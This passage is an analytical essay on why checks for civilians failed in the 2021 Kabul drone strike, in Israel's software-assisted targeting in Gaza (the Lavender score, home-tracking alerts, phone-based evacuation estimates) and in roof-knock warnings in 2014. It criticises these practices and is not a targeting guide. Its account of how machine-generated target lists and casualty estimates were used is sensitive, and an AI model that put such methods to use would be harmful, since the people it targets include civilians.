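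If the flight lasted about 21 seconds, the agency's staff probably had too little time to see the children, become sure enough to speak up, reach the strike cell and persuade someone to act. It is more useful to ask why the warning did not come earlier. It isn't clear that the military had told the agency it was about to fire. Mick Mulroy, a former CIA officer and Pentagon official with no first-hand knowledge of the strike, told CNN that if the agency's watchers had no way to know, "there's something really wrong there".

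Analysts watched from Qatar, according to The Washington Times (2021), and the officer who made the decision to strike was in Kabul. Accounts differ on who that officer was. The Washington Times reported that Said named Major General Christopher Donahue, the ground force commander, while *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* (Lambert, 2021) attributes the decision to the strike cell's commander.

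In an arrangement like this, a warning depends on somebody volunteering it at the right moment. The strike cell could instead have told everyone with a camera on the house that it meant to fire in one minute, and asked who could see civilians. The call would have taken a few seconds and prompted the CIA's analysts to report what they could see while the missile was still on the drone, although they may not have seen the children until the last moments.

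Just Security reports that the strike cell also did not know that one of Ahmadi's stops was the office of an American aid group, which no camera could have shown. This kind of gap was well known, because in 2015 a US aircrew had attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, without a proper no-strike list to hand. The child appeared on the video two minutes before launch, but the car first reached the office at 9:35 a.m. and went back at 2:00 p.m., so someone had most of a working day to look up the address.

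### Two inquiries compared

Central Command finished its inquiry about a week and a half after the strike and never released it. In September, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a separate review by Said, who spent 45 days on it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Accountability for Erroneous Kabul Strike Up to Combatant Commands*. Said's report is also secret, so the public record consists mainly of his briefing on 3 November and a one-page summary, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). ("CIVCAS" means civilian casualties.) His team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved, and reconstructed the events without relying on the earlier work.

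The two inquiries agree on the main cause. The people involved sincerely believed that they were stopping an attack, and they interpreted harmless behaviour to fit that belief. Said also cited "execution errors" and "communication breakdowns" and found no violation of the law of war. The 66 pages include details missing from his summary, such as the package and the gate, and complicate his account in two places.

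The first is the urgency of the threat. In his summary, Said defends the decision partly by citing intelligence that indicated imminent attacks. But one of Central Command's interviewees said that by the time the car parked, newer intelligence indicated the airport attack would not happen until the following day. Khan reports that military personnel were worried about losing the car, which was reasonable because a car in Kabul traffic is easy to lose and much harder to hit without killing passers-by. But the cell had followed the car since breakfast without losing it, and it had just parked behind a closed gate. Waiting an hour would have carried some risk, but it would have given everyone with a camera far more time to see who lived there.

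Said and McKenzie seem to disagree about whether the cell was rushed. Said stressed that the operators had only hours to do what took him weeks, while McKenzie insisted that "this was not a rushed strike". Both descriptions fit, because the cell spent eight hours watching the car but two minutes watching the house where it killed people.

The pages also complicate the official account of the aftermath. Said's summary says the first public messages were wrong because officials relied on hurried reviews that they believed were sound. But six of the nine witnesses in Central Command's inquiry described learning immediately after the strike that civilians were in the area and might have died. Within three hours analysts had assessed that at least three children were dead, and an officer told this to Donahue and Rear Admiral Peter Vasely, the other senior commander in Afghanistan. Central Command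 nevertheless announced that day that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties. A few hours later it acknowledged that there might be some, and blamed secondary explosions. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called it "righteous".

The analysts' finding may never have reached the people writing the statements. Said told reporters that he had found nobody twisting information. But his summary does not mention the three-hour assessment, so anyone who read only the summary would think the military was slow to find out. The public learned the truth largely because the Times spoke to Ahmadi's family and colleagues and published its findings on 10 September. Central Command admitted the mistake a week later.

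Neither public record describes what the CIA saw. The 66 pages refer to a drone outside military control and recommend better coordination, but they do not mention the children.

### The "honest mistake" finding and its critics

Steven Kwon, the president of Ahmadi's employer, said that according to the inspector general "there was a mistake but no one acted wrongly", and asked how that could be. CIVIC, which works to protect civilians in conflict, objected that the finding treated an old problem as a one-off, when investigators had already found the same faults in American strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Somalia (CIVIC, 2021). The political scientist Micah Zenko told The Intercept that the military had received recommendations like Said's many times after similar incidents (*No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*).

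Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* criticizes the inquiry itself. It contrasts the secrecy with the Kunduz case, in which the Pentagon released a lightly redacted 120-page report. The article's writer had advised Médecins Sans Frontières in that case. The article questions the choice of Said, an Air Force general, to investigate drone warfare and suggests a civilian investigator or a formal court of inquiry instead. It adds that Said disclosed the child only when a reporter asked, and that his remark about having to look for the child could be evidence of negligence. Without his legal analysis, nobody outside the Pentagon can check his conclusion that there was no negligence.

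Said concluded that the strike cell's conclusions were wrong but "not unreasonable", given what it knew, the threat and the stress of the bombing three days before. He left any discipline to commanders, who could retrain people, fire them or withdraw their qualifications. The Pentagon later said it would punish nobody, according to Truthout's *Report Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed in 2021 Drone Strike*.

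Said may be right about the individuals. It is hard to call operators negligent for missing a blurred figure while doing their assigned job. But if nobody has the job of looking for children, nobody is neglecting a duty when a child goes unnoticed, and an inquiry into individual fault will find none. Whoever designed the strike cell and set its procedures is responsible for that omission, which could be a serious failure even if the people on shift made honest mistakes. The public version of Said's findings does not name anyone responsible for the cell's design or procedures.

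### Said's recommendations and the 2022 plan

Said made three recommendations, which he limited in his summary to strikes under time pressure and in cities. Strike cells should have procedures against confirmation bias. They should share more information during an operation, both within the cell and with supporting units elsewhere. The military should also review how it checks for civilians before a strike.

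For the first of these, CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reported, he proposed a "red team", people whose job is to challenge the reading of the intelligence. Unlike a civilian observer, a red team would ask what else a man with a laptop bag and some jugs might be doing. It would be most useful in the middle of the day, when there was time to look up an office. In the last two minutes it would be more likely to argue about the car than to count the people around it. Better information sharing might have brought the CIA's warning sooner. The third recommendation comes closest to addressing the child on the video, but it calls for a review of procedures and doesn't specify whether the result would be a person at a screen, a checklist or a training course.

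In August 2022 the Pentagon published its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, and told the Times that the plan drew on the Kabul strike. As Khan describes it, the plan includes a system to reduce the risk of confirmation bias and of misidentifying targets, training on cognitive bias, and "civilian harm assessment cells". It also gives the military ways to respond to victims beyond condolence payments. When she wrote in January 2023, the Pentagon was still developing the policy, and none of Ahmadi's surviving relatives had received any money from the US government.

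Much of this was aimed at the right problem. Ahmadi died because analysts misidentified him, and a system that caught such errors by mid-afternoon would have saved the whole family without anyone having to spot a child. But training has to work under the pressure of a day like 29 August, when everyone expected a bomb, and people who assess harm afterwards cannot stop a strike. Khan's account of the plan does not mention anyone watching for civilians as the missile leaves the drone. The programme's work on no-strike lists, before the 2025 staff cuts, was the part that could have put an office like Ahmadi's on a strike cell's map.

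## Gaza, 2023 onwards: phone signals in place of a fresh look at the house

On 7 October 2023 fighters led by Hamas attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking roughly 250 hostages. Israel responded with one of the most intense bombing campaigns of recent times, and software generated many of the targets. Unlike the strike cell in Kabul, which had live video of a courtyard and misread it, officers who worked on the strikes in Gaza say they often approved an attack on a house without any picture of it. They knew that a wanted man's phone had reached his home, sometimes hours earlier, and had a calculated estimate of how many other people were inside.

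### From a score to an address

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) describes the process based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used the software in the war. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published it with its partner Local Call. The officers spoke anonymously, and the military disputes much of their account.

Engineers trained Lavender, the program at the centre of his account, on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group. The program then used mass surveillance data to compare most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with those members, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book on such systems by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of what could raise a score, such as being in a WhatsApp group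 with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

Officers chose the score above which a person became a target. B., a senior officer, said they lowered it on days when they ran short of targets. At its peak the list reportedly held 37,000 people, most of them junior, though the military denies keeping any such kill list. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and judged 90% of them correct. Commanders then allowed officers to act on the list without looking at the intelligence behind each name. If that rate held throughout, about 3,700 people did not belong on the list. The check also covered only membership of Hamas, not how well the army knew where these men slept or who slept near them.

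To bomb a man at home, officers also needed an address. The army had mapped every home in Gaza before the war, Abraham told Screen Daily. If a phone's signals kept coming from one apartment, intelligence staff presumed that the phone's owner lived there, according to The Film Verdict. Officers then loaded names from the list into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?". These programs followed thousands of people at once and automatically alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. One officer told +972 Magazine that he once added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped.

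Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, describes a very similar method without naming the program. He and his colleagues at The New York Times interviewed more than 100 Israeli soldiers and officials. When a phone seemed to be near its owner's address, software flagged and recorded the calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to them to judge whether they had found a militant.

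Officers preferred to strike homes because the surveillance system could find people most easily there. Alerts that a targeted man was home therefore tended to arrive when his wife and children were most likely to be there too.

### A twenty-second check on the man

A person reviewed each target between the alert and the approval. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each one, dozens of times a day, checking that the marked person was male. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the software had probably made a mistake. If the voice was a man's, B. could approve the bombing, subject to an estimate of civilian casualties.

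This was a weak check of identity, and it gave B. no information about who else was in the house. It also could not detect what he called the most common error, in which a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Suppose, with invented figures, that out of 100 tracked phones, 85 are with the intended man, 10 are with another man or boy, and 5 are with a woman. The check removes the 5 phones held by women, leaving 95, of which 85 are correct. The 20 seconds of listening have raised the chance of having the right man from 85% to about 89%.

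The figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer, and practice differed between units. Kingsley found that some officers would confirm that a man was a militant only after overhearing him discuss his role in Hamas's military wing, while three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military told the Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. It told +972 Magazine that its software merely assists officers, and that an analyst must independently verify every target.

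The stricter practice is much better at keeping a misidentified plumber off the list. But like any positive identification, it covers only the target, so the officer learns nothing about children in the next room unless the call happens to pick them up.

### Eight in the evening, three in the morning

The alert could also be old by the time the bomb fell. One officer told +972 Magazine about a target who, according to intelligence, was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., after the man had moved with his family to another house. Two other families with children were in the building. Three of the officers had witnessed a strike on a family home whose target turned out to be elsewhere, and one said this had happened to him many times.

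Kingsley reports a separate strike in mid-November 2023 on a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad. It came seven hours after intelligence officers last checked where he was and who was with him. The strike killed two women, and he survived because he had left. Eight officers told the Times that several hours often passed between the assessment of the risk to civilians and the strike.

Part of the explanation may be that the air force bombed houses in batches. B. described it arriving at 5 a.m. to bomb all the houses his team had marked. Men came home in the evening, but officers said some then went to sleep elsewhere, including underground. If a wanted man had a one in ten chance of leaving in any given hour (an invented rate), the chance that he had left within seven hours would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%.

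Legally, his departure matters more than the arrival of another civilian would, because once he has gone the house is no longer a military objective, unless it has some other military use. Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to call off the strike if this becomes apparent. It did not become apparent here, seemingly because nobody checked again after 8 p.m.

Officers could often have checked the location again before a strike. The man was already in a tracking program, and a source told +972 Magazine that officers sometimes double-checked the location and sometimes decided that a sighting within the last few hours was enough. New information would not necessarily have come too late for the pilot. In Ynetnews' *The hardest moments were when hostages were killed by our strikes*, a collection of interviews with Israeli Air Force planners, an officer says that during the June 2025 campaign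 against Iran he changed the missions of some flights three times while they were in the air. That was a different theatre and a shorter war, but if the air force can redirect a jet in flight, it can also tell the pilot that a target has left.

### Two people on paper, fourteen in the house

In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence staff spent a long time verifying how many people were in a house before an attack. In this war, software did most of the counting for low-ranking targets. It used an average, like those American analysts take from density tables, and adjusted it for evacuation.

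Seventeen soldiers and officials described the method to the Times. The military split Gaza into 620 sectors, typically covering a few city blocks, and used the signals reaching cell towers to work out roughly how many phones were still on in each sector. By comparing phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels, it estimated what share of residents had stayed. Officers then assumed the residents of any one building had left at the same rate as everyone around them.

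Take an invented house with 10 listed residents, in a sector that the army judges to be 80% evacuated. The estimate is

10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 people.

In fact, nobody in this family has left, and four displaced relatives from another town have moved in, so 14 people are inside. The consequences of the mistake depend on how many civilian deaths an officer may accept without asking a superior.

| Limit per strike | Decision on the estimate of 2 | Decision on the true figure of 14 |
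|---|---|---|
| 5 | Go ahead | Stop, or ask a superior |
| 10 | Go ahead | Stop, or ask a superior |
| 20 | Go ahead | Go ahead |

On the afternoon of 7 October the military leadership set the limit at 20 civilians, even for the lowest-ranking fighters. B. remembered a limit of 15 in the first week, then 5, then something higher again. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli troops. A correct count would not have changed the decision about this house on the first day of the war. The error began to matter as the rules tightened, because a limit of 10 could protect the 14 people there only if somebody knew how many there were.

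The method can go wrong even when the figure for the sector is exactly right. Imagine ten houses of ten people each, where eight whole families flee and two stay. The sector is 80% empty, and the estimate for every house is two people. In reality eight of the houses contain nobody and the other two contain ten people each. Now an alert arrives that a wanted man has come home to one of them. That makes it much likelier that his house is one of the two full ones, so the best guess for it is nearer ten than two. Applying the sector's evacuation rate throws this information away. (Some fighters may have sent their families south and stayed behind alone, in which case ten is too many. But nobody can tell which kind of household it is from the number of phones in the surrounding blocks.)

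Most of the other weaknesses also lower the estimate. A resident whose phone has no power appears to have left, and power and network cuts were frequent in Gaza. Guests are not on the list of residents, and three officers pointed out to the Times that people crowd together in a war. Location is also uncertain, since a phone that seems to be in one neighbourhood may be in the next. Human Rights Watch (2024) questioned whether cell tower data is accurate enough for military decisions at all, in a study that drew partly on residents' personal data that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake.

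Kingsley's clearest example is the house of the Malaka family in Zeitoun, on the edge of Gaza City. Sixteen people lived there before the war. Two brothers who survived the Israeli strike on 16 November 2023 drew the Times a family tree naming their relatives. They say 52 people were on the lower two floors and at least 42 died. The military said it was trying to destroy a tunnel, so the target was not a man whom software had tracked to his home. But the formula would have given an estimate of only a handful of people in the building, because the neighbourhood was mostly empty. Phone reception had also failed across Gaza several hours before the strike, so even an officer who tried to trace the residents' phones one by one might have concluded that nobody was there.

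From November 2023, senior officers in the American Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing badly wrong assessments. That November and December, Israeli Air Force analysts urged colleagues to use drones more to look for civilians. Internal assessments that the Times reviewed show little or no response for at least several weeks. The air force was supposed to recheck the estimates of civilian presence but did not always do so, so the missing last check was partly a failure to follow an existing procedure.

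The army also could not learn from its errors. Officers told +972 Magazine that it had stopped checking whom it killed in strikes on junior targets, and 11 officers told the Times that even formal reviews rarely tried to count dead civilians. So nobody outside the military, and probably nobody inside it, can say how often the estimate was wrong or by how much.

### Why a signal cannot confirm itself

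When a phone's location has put a man on the list of people to strike tonight, checking the same phone again is a poor way to find out whether he is really there. The second reading will only show that the phone is still in the house. If the phone is wrongly linked to the man, for example because he gave it to his brother last month, every later reading will repeat the mistake. Likewise, when officers infer from silent phones that the people in the house have left, finding the phones still silent later adds almost no evidence that they left.

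Camera surveillance can also be wrong, but for different reasons than phone signals, such as cloud, darkness or a tired analyst. A power cut in Zeitoun can cut off the phones in a house, but it does not hide a woman carrying water inside. When two sources fail for unrelated reasons, their agreement is stronger evidence than either source alone, and their disagreement is a reason to stop the strike.

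Even so, a second reading of the phone could well have caught the man who moved house between 8 p.m. and 3 a.m., if he took his phone with him. A drone cannot see through a roof, so at 3 a.m. it would have shown the Malaka house as a dark building with nobody outside. It would have had to watch in daylight, while people went in and out for food and water, to find out that some 50 people were living there.

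Hacking the target's phone gave the most information about people indoors. Three officers told the Times that they sometimes did this to listen to the conversations around the phone. In some cases they could also tell which way the target was facing and how many floors he had climbed. Officers sometimes also traced the phones of the building's other pre-war residents, which could take more than an hour.

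| Check before release | What it can show about the target | What it can show about everyone else | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another reading of his phone's location | Whether the phone is still there | Nothing | He left it behind or gave it away |
| Listening to a call | Whether the speaker is a man, and perhaps which man | Little, apart from background noise | A male relative has the phone |
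| Listening through the hacked handset | Whether he is in the room | Voices nearby | Sleeping or silent people, or a dead battery |
| Tracing the other residents' phones | Nothing | Which of the listed residents are there | Guests, small children, a network failure |
| Watching the house by drone from the afternoon | Arrivals and departures | A rough count of people going in and out | Darkness, and anyone who stays indoors |

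No single row answers both questions, though the third comes closest. An officer with a few minutes could combine the first and third. With only seconds available, it would be safer to assume that everyone on the list is at home, with no reduction for evacuation. In the invented house, that gives a count of 10, which is below the actual 14 but still high enough to stop the strike under a limit of 5.

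### The military's answer

The Israeli military told +972 Magazine that it examines each target individually, weighing the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians, and does not attack when the harm would be excessive. In its statement to the Times, it acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its methods complied with the law. It called the war "unprecedented" and cited the scale of the Hamas attack, fighters hiding among civilians, and tunnels, all of which affect what precautions are feasible. The statement included no answer to the paper's questions about the phone model.

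The officers who spoke to Abraham agreed that Hamas ran tunnels under hospitals and schools and put military assets close to civilian buildings, which makes bystanders harder to count. But they also said the army routinely bombed suspected militants in homes where there was no military activity, and the tunnels do not explain that choice.

Supporters of the software also argue that grief can distort a soldier's judgment. B., who had lost people on 7 October, said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had buried a friend two days before. He may well be right about choosing names, but the dispute over last checks concerns the hours after that choice. In those hours, a grieving soldier with a recent image of the house would still have had better information than a program using the wrong number of residents.

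Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha defended the phone-monitoring system in October 2023 as imperfect but sufficient, saying "it gives you the information you need to make a decision". A figure for a few city blocks may be enough for ordering troops into a district or deciding where to send leaflets, but it doesn't show how many people are in the one house about to be bombed.

The most serious defence is that nobody could have checked every house. One officer argued that a senior commander was worth an analyst's time, and that for a junior militant the army had to accept the software's margin of error and some civilian deaths. But a foot soldier asleep at home is seldom an urgent target, so the strike can usually wait until an analyst is free. Killing him also has less military value than killing a commander, so it can justify fewer civilian deaths.

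How long the army worked this way is unclear. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, because commanders wanted to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. That is hard to reconcile with other officers' statements that the army approved automatic use of the list about two weeks into the war and kept adding names as its ground forces entered Gaza. The officers agreed that the practice had ended by April 2024. By then most homes were damaged or destroyed and most of the population had moved, so the tracking programs had few addresses to work from.

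### Officers who knew who was inside

Testimony from September 2026 suggests that missing information was only part of the problem. For *‘NAZA’*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, Abraham and Rachel Szor (2026) interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They describe one officer who knew in real time of hundreds of cases in which families were at home. He heard a television, prayers, a crying baby and a man talking to his wife, and then he cleared the strike. Asked why, he answered that the objective was "to destroy".

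Another man in the film listened to two young sisters to learn when their father, a suspected Hamas operative, would be home. The strike killed both girls and the rest of the family, and he then learned that the father had not been there, according to Screen Daily. Officers also said that hearing the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone was enough to set off an airstrike (Balmer, 2026, *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, Reuters). A child's phone is a fresh source, separate from the father's, so by the reasoning above it should have been a better check on his presence. It was also direct evidence that a child was in the house, but the officers used it only to check for the father.

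Abraham and Szor conclude that killing civilians was the aim, and they cite a UN commission and human rights groups that have called the campaign a genocide. Israel rejects that charge and says it goes to great lengths to avoid harming civilians. In the opinion essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that the software made mass bombing look like thousands of separate lawful decisions, and that one can learn very little about who dies from a signature given in seconds. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* notes that Israel condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it. In the Jewish Chronicle opinion piece *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, Zlochin (2026) replies that the estimates belong to a system for reducing casualties, and questions whether the witnesses had first-hand knowledge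 of the decisions they describe.

Zlochin's doubt is reasonable for some witnesses, since an analyst who reports that a man is home may never see how a commander weighs the strike. It is less reasonable for an officer who says he gave the clearance himself, and the Times separately interviewed more than 25 people who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Zlochin is also right that estimating civilian deaths is a safeguard in principle, but an estimate does not prevent a strike on a family of eight if the limit is well above eight. In the case where the officer had heard the baby, the limit was 20, so another look at the house would have changed nothing.

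AURDIP's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, which republishes another +972 investigation, reports that army commanders did abort strikes when they had specific, definite intelligence that an Israeli hostage was present. When the intelligence was unclear and hostages were only likely to be near the target, they routinely let the strike proceed. Six sources described dozens of strikes that probably endangered or killed hostages.

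This rule applied the narrow reading of "becomes apparent", even though the army had every reason to want the hostages alive. Planners interviewed by Ynetnews called killing hostages their greatest nightmare. The rule still failed, because it required proof that someone was there before a strike was stopped, and there is rarely proof that a person is in a sealed room or a tunnel. A Palestinian family inside a house is in much the same position, and the number of deaths permitted is higher.

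Official scrutiny has been slower. In December 2024 the military said that a panel appointed by its chief of staff was investigating hundreds of strikes, but at that point it had charged no one. Ben Daniel writes that in January 2026 Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a death toll of around 70,000 after long disputing the Gaza Health Ministry's figures. The ministry's count does not separate fighters from civilians, and an overall total does not show how many people died in houses the target had already left.

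### The strike aimed at Mohammed Deif

The same military worked very differently for its most important targets. On 13 July 2024 intelligence located Mohammed Deif, the head of Hamas's military wing, in a compound for displaced people in western Khan Younis. Planners from an air force unit of more than 100 people that matches bombs to valuable targets told Ynetnews that two small bombs landed four hours after they received the mission. In that time they weighed how likely the structures were to collapse, how many displaced civilians might die and whether other senior militants were present. The unit routinely models what happens if the target is in a different room or on a different floor, and legal advisers sit in the operations room.

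The strike still killed at least 57 people, according to an Airwars count cited by Kingsley, who writes of several missiles where the planners mention two bombs. By the planners' account, commanders knew that civilians were all around when they attacked. Whether that was lawful depends on how much military advantage Deif's death offered and whether he could have been attacked somewhere with fewer civilians. But senior officers were asked that question, with recent information about the place, and no such review took place for the family in the building bombed at 3 a.m. The planners do not say what surveillance there was of the compound in the last minutes, when people could still have walked in.

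Such careful checks take a lot of staff. During the 2025 campaign against Iran, one officer in the unit had up to ten teams preparing 20 targets for the next three hours, which would come to 160 a day if they kept up that pace around the clock. The army said it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the Gaza war, or about 430 a day. The figures are not directly comparable, because other headquarters also planned strikes, but they give a rough idea of how many more planners the army would have needed, or how many fewer strikes it could have carried out, if it had spent four hours examining each house.

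A smaller unit, which hunts people who took part in the 7 October attack, goes further in locating its targets. In Ynetnews' *'The mission will be completed'*, two of its members spend months tracing one man to a building and then to the room where he slept. On the night of the strike, air force, intelligence and operations staff gather in one room or join by phone. Someone could ask them in a few seconds who is asleep in the room next to his, and whether anyone has looked since dark.

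## Roof knocking and other warnings as a way to empty a building

An attacker who doesn't know who is in a building can warn the occupants to leave. In the Israeli military's procedure, staff phone or text the residents, an aircraft fires a small munition at the roof, and after a wait a bomb destroys the building. The shot at the roof is known as a roof knock. *The Practice of "Roof Knocking" from the Perspective of International Law* (Shemla Kadosh, 2021) traces its first use to Operation Cast Lead, Israel's 2008–09 offensive in Gaza.

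A warning is meant to get people out of a building, and a last check is still needed to see who remains. If nobody has checked since the warning, the pilot knows only that some people may have left.

### The duty to warn

Article 57(2)(c) of the First Additional Protocol requires attackers to give "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". The guest post *Israel’s use of law and warnings in Gaza* notes that the rule is also customary law, so it binds Israel, which never joined the Protocol.

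*IDF Conduct of Operations during the 2014 Gaza Conflict*, a chapter on the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) in Israel's official report on the war, interprets the rule as requiring a warning that civilians can understand and that gives them enough time to protect themselves. Attackers need not warn civilians when they depend on surprise, must act fast, or would endanger their own forces by giving a warning, according to the findings of a commission of inquiry into the same war, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2015).

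The exception for surprise exempts many strikes from the rule, because a person who is the target can leave if warned. On 3 August 2014 Israel gave no warning before bombing a house where Danian Mansour, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, was with other militants, because it expected a warning to defeat the strike's purpose. Eight civilians died, according to media reports. Warnings therefore mainly protect people in buildings that are themselves the target, such as rocket stores. Many of the homes that Israeli officers described bombing after October 2023 became targets because a man had just returned, and a phone call would have let him leave again. The New York Times investigation by Kingsley and colleagues found that Israel sharply reduced its use of roof knocks from the first day of that war.

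Israel and the UN commission agree that civilians who stay after a warning keep their protection, and that the attacker still has every other duty, including the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that would cause excessive harm. In July 2014, Hamas's interior ministry urged Gazans to ignore the warnings and stay at home. Israel says it did not treat people who followed that advice as voluntary human shields, and that it counted them in full when it weighed the expected harm. Israeli orders also required commanders never to assume that a warned building was empty and to make a timely assessment of who was there, so on paper the procedure already included a last check after the warning.

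### Buildings that emptied

Warnings often worked in 2014. The UN commission received information about more than 200 residential buildings that Israeli aircraft destroyed without killing anyone, because the residents had already left. One was Zafer 4, a 12-storey tower in Gaza City where more than 400 displaced people were living. Israel says its staff began phoning occupants and neighbours over an hour before the strike, followed the calls with a roof knock, phoned again, and verified that the tower was empty. Nobody died, but around 20 people in surrounding buildings were reportedly injured. In this strike and three similar ones that week, residents alerted one another and helped older people out, but most lost everything they owned.

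Israel says it gave specific warnings before more than 1,000 attacks, and that its own assessments found roof knocking "highly effective". It gives no figure for how many warned buildings still had people in them.

The UN commission examined 15 strikes in detail, which by its figures killed 216 people, 115 of them children. It found that warnings had reportedly preceded two of the strikes, which killed 28 people. It heard unconfirmed reports of a roof knock before two more, which killed 20, and heard of no warning before the other eleven, which killed 168. Civilians died in all 15 strikes, so they can't show how often warnings fail.

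Even a warning that nearly everyone obeys can leave people in a building. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 20 residents has a 95% chance of getting out in time. If their chances are independent, the building is completely empty only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Families usually leave together, which improves the odds. If the 20 people are five families, each with a 95% chance, the building is empty about 77% of the time, so a commander who took the warning as proof that it was empty would be wrong in nearly one case out of four.

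### The Kaware house

On 8 July 2014 Israel bombed the home of the Kaware family in Khan Younis, a three-storey building where five related families lived. Israel said Hamas was using it for military purposes. Before the bombing, the military phoned the wife of one of the sons and fired at the roof. The bomb killed eight or nine people, six of them children, and injured at least 25.

The accounts that the commission collected differ on what happened between the call and the bomb, and each points to a different remedy.

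| Account | What happened after the call | What might have saved people |
|---|---|---|
| Two witnesses | The first missile came after 3 to 5 minutes, and the bomb about 10 minutes after the call | A longer wait |
| B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights group | The roof shot came about an hour later, and people who had left were returning to look at the damage | A watch on the entrance until release |
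| One witness, and an unverified video | People stayed to protect the house and show the pilot that civilians were there | Postponing the strike |
| Israel's Military Advocate General | Residents left, and several people returned after the bomb had dropped | A shorter fall, or a bomb that the crew could divert |

Several witnesses denied that anyone stayed on purpose and said there was too little time to get everyone out. The military's account changed. In July it called the strike a "tragic mistake" and said the residents had not heeded the warning, according to a Reuters report in The Forward's *Israel ‘Pinpoint’ Strikes Kill Mostly Gaza Innocents*. In September the Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, said they had heeded it and some people had then come back. He closed the case without a criminal investigation but recommended a review of how the air force carries out such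 strikes.

If the first account is right, the family needed more time to leave, but if B'Tselem is right, a longer wait would have led more people to go back inside. No fixed waiting time solves both problems, because a wait long enough for a grandmother to get down from the third floor is also long enough for her son to go back for his papers. The crew has to watch the building to tell which problem it faces.

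The check failed even in the advocate general's account, which is the most favourable to the crew. Somebody saw people approaching the house, but the bomb was already falling and nobody could divert it.

The same Reuters report shows that watching a target could lead the military to call off a strike. Hundreds of neighbours had gathered around a house in Beit Hanoun after its residents got a warning call, and by the time of the report the air strike had not come. The military said it had called off other attacks when large numbers of neighbours gathered to defend a home. A family still on the stairs calls for the same decision but is much harder to see from the air than a crowd.

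### Warnings that people misread

At about 4:30 a.m. on 29 July 2014 something hit the Dheir family's house in Rafah. The family didn't realise it was a warning until neighbours told them to get out. About five minutes after the first hit, a bomb struck, and 19 of the 22 people in the house died, nine of them children. Rescuers found many of the bodies just outside the house and others in the rubble of the stairs. (Nobody has confirmed that the first hit was a roof knock, though the commission thought it was probably a warning.)

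A small explosion on a roof can be hard to recognise as a warning, especially during a bombardment, when other missiles are landing nearby. Where blocks stand wall to wall, people on the lower floors can't tell whose roof was hit, so they don't know whether running into the street will take them away from the bomb or towards it. Phone calls can be unclear in the same way. In a recording that the Israeli military published, an officer gives a man five minutes to leave because a neighbouring building is about to be hit. The commission pointed out that people warned this way aren't told which way to run.

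A warning shot can also harm people directly. The commission cites a report by Physicians for Human Rights that a possible roof knock near the Al Sayam family's home shattered glass and killed a cousin. On 1 August, a strike hit the roof of the Al Farra family's house in Khan Younis. The family ran out, as people are supposed to do after a warning, and a missile killed nine of them in the street about 70 metres away. It is uncertain whether the first strike was a warning.

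People who obey a warning may move to another building that is then struck. Naim Balatah took his family to his brother's house in Jabaliya on 29 July because the military had told them that day to evacuate their own. Missiles hit the brother's house that afternoon, apparently without warning, and killed 11 of the 17 people inside. The Kilani family left Beit Lahiya after leaflets told residents to move to the centre of the Strip, and ended up in a Gaza City office tower. Two days later, a strike aimed at an Islamic Jihad commander killed all seven of them and four relatives. Estimates of civilian harm tend to miss visitors like these, and the attacker's own warnings had helped to move both families there.

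The commission concluded that roof knocking "is not effective, in particular if not combined with other specific warnings". The law professor Laurie Blank objected that the commission had judged the warnings by whether people survived, which depends on many things outside the attacker's control. Opinio Juris' *The Gaza Report's Treatment of Warnings* (2015) replied that the commission never inferred that a warning was ineffective just because civilians had died. The reply is right about the reasoning, since an attacker can judge beforehand whether people can recognise a bang as a warning and whether five minutes is enough to empty a three-storey house. But the commission's wording slightly overstates its evidence, since Israel used roof knocks on all four of the large buildings that emptied in August. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a knock works as the last step after phone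 calls but works poorly as the first warning.

Shemla Kadosh defends roof knocking, arguing that it is effective, that conditions in Gaza make it necessary, and that it goes beyond what the law requires. The last claim is fair when a phone call has already given everyone time to leave, but weaker when the knock is the only warning, because the knock itself must then meet the legal standard.

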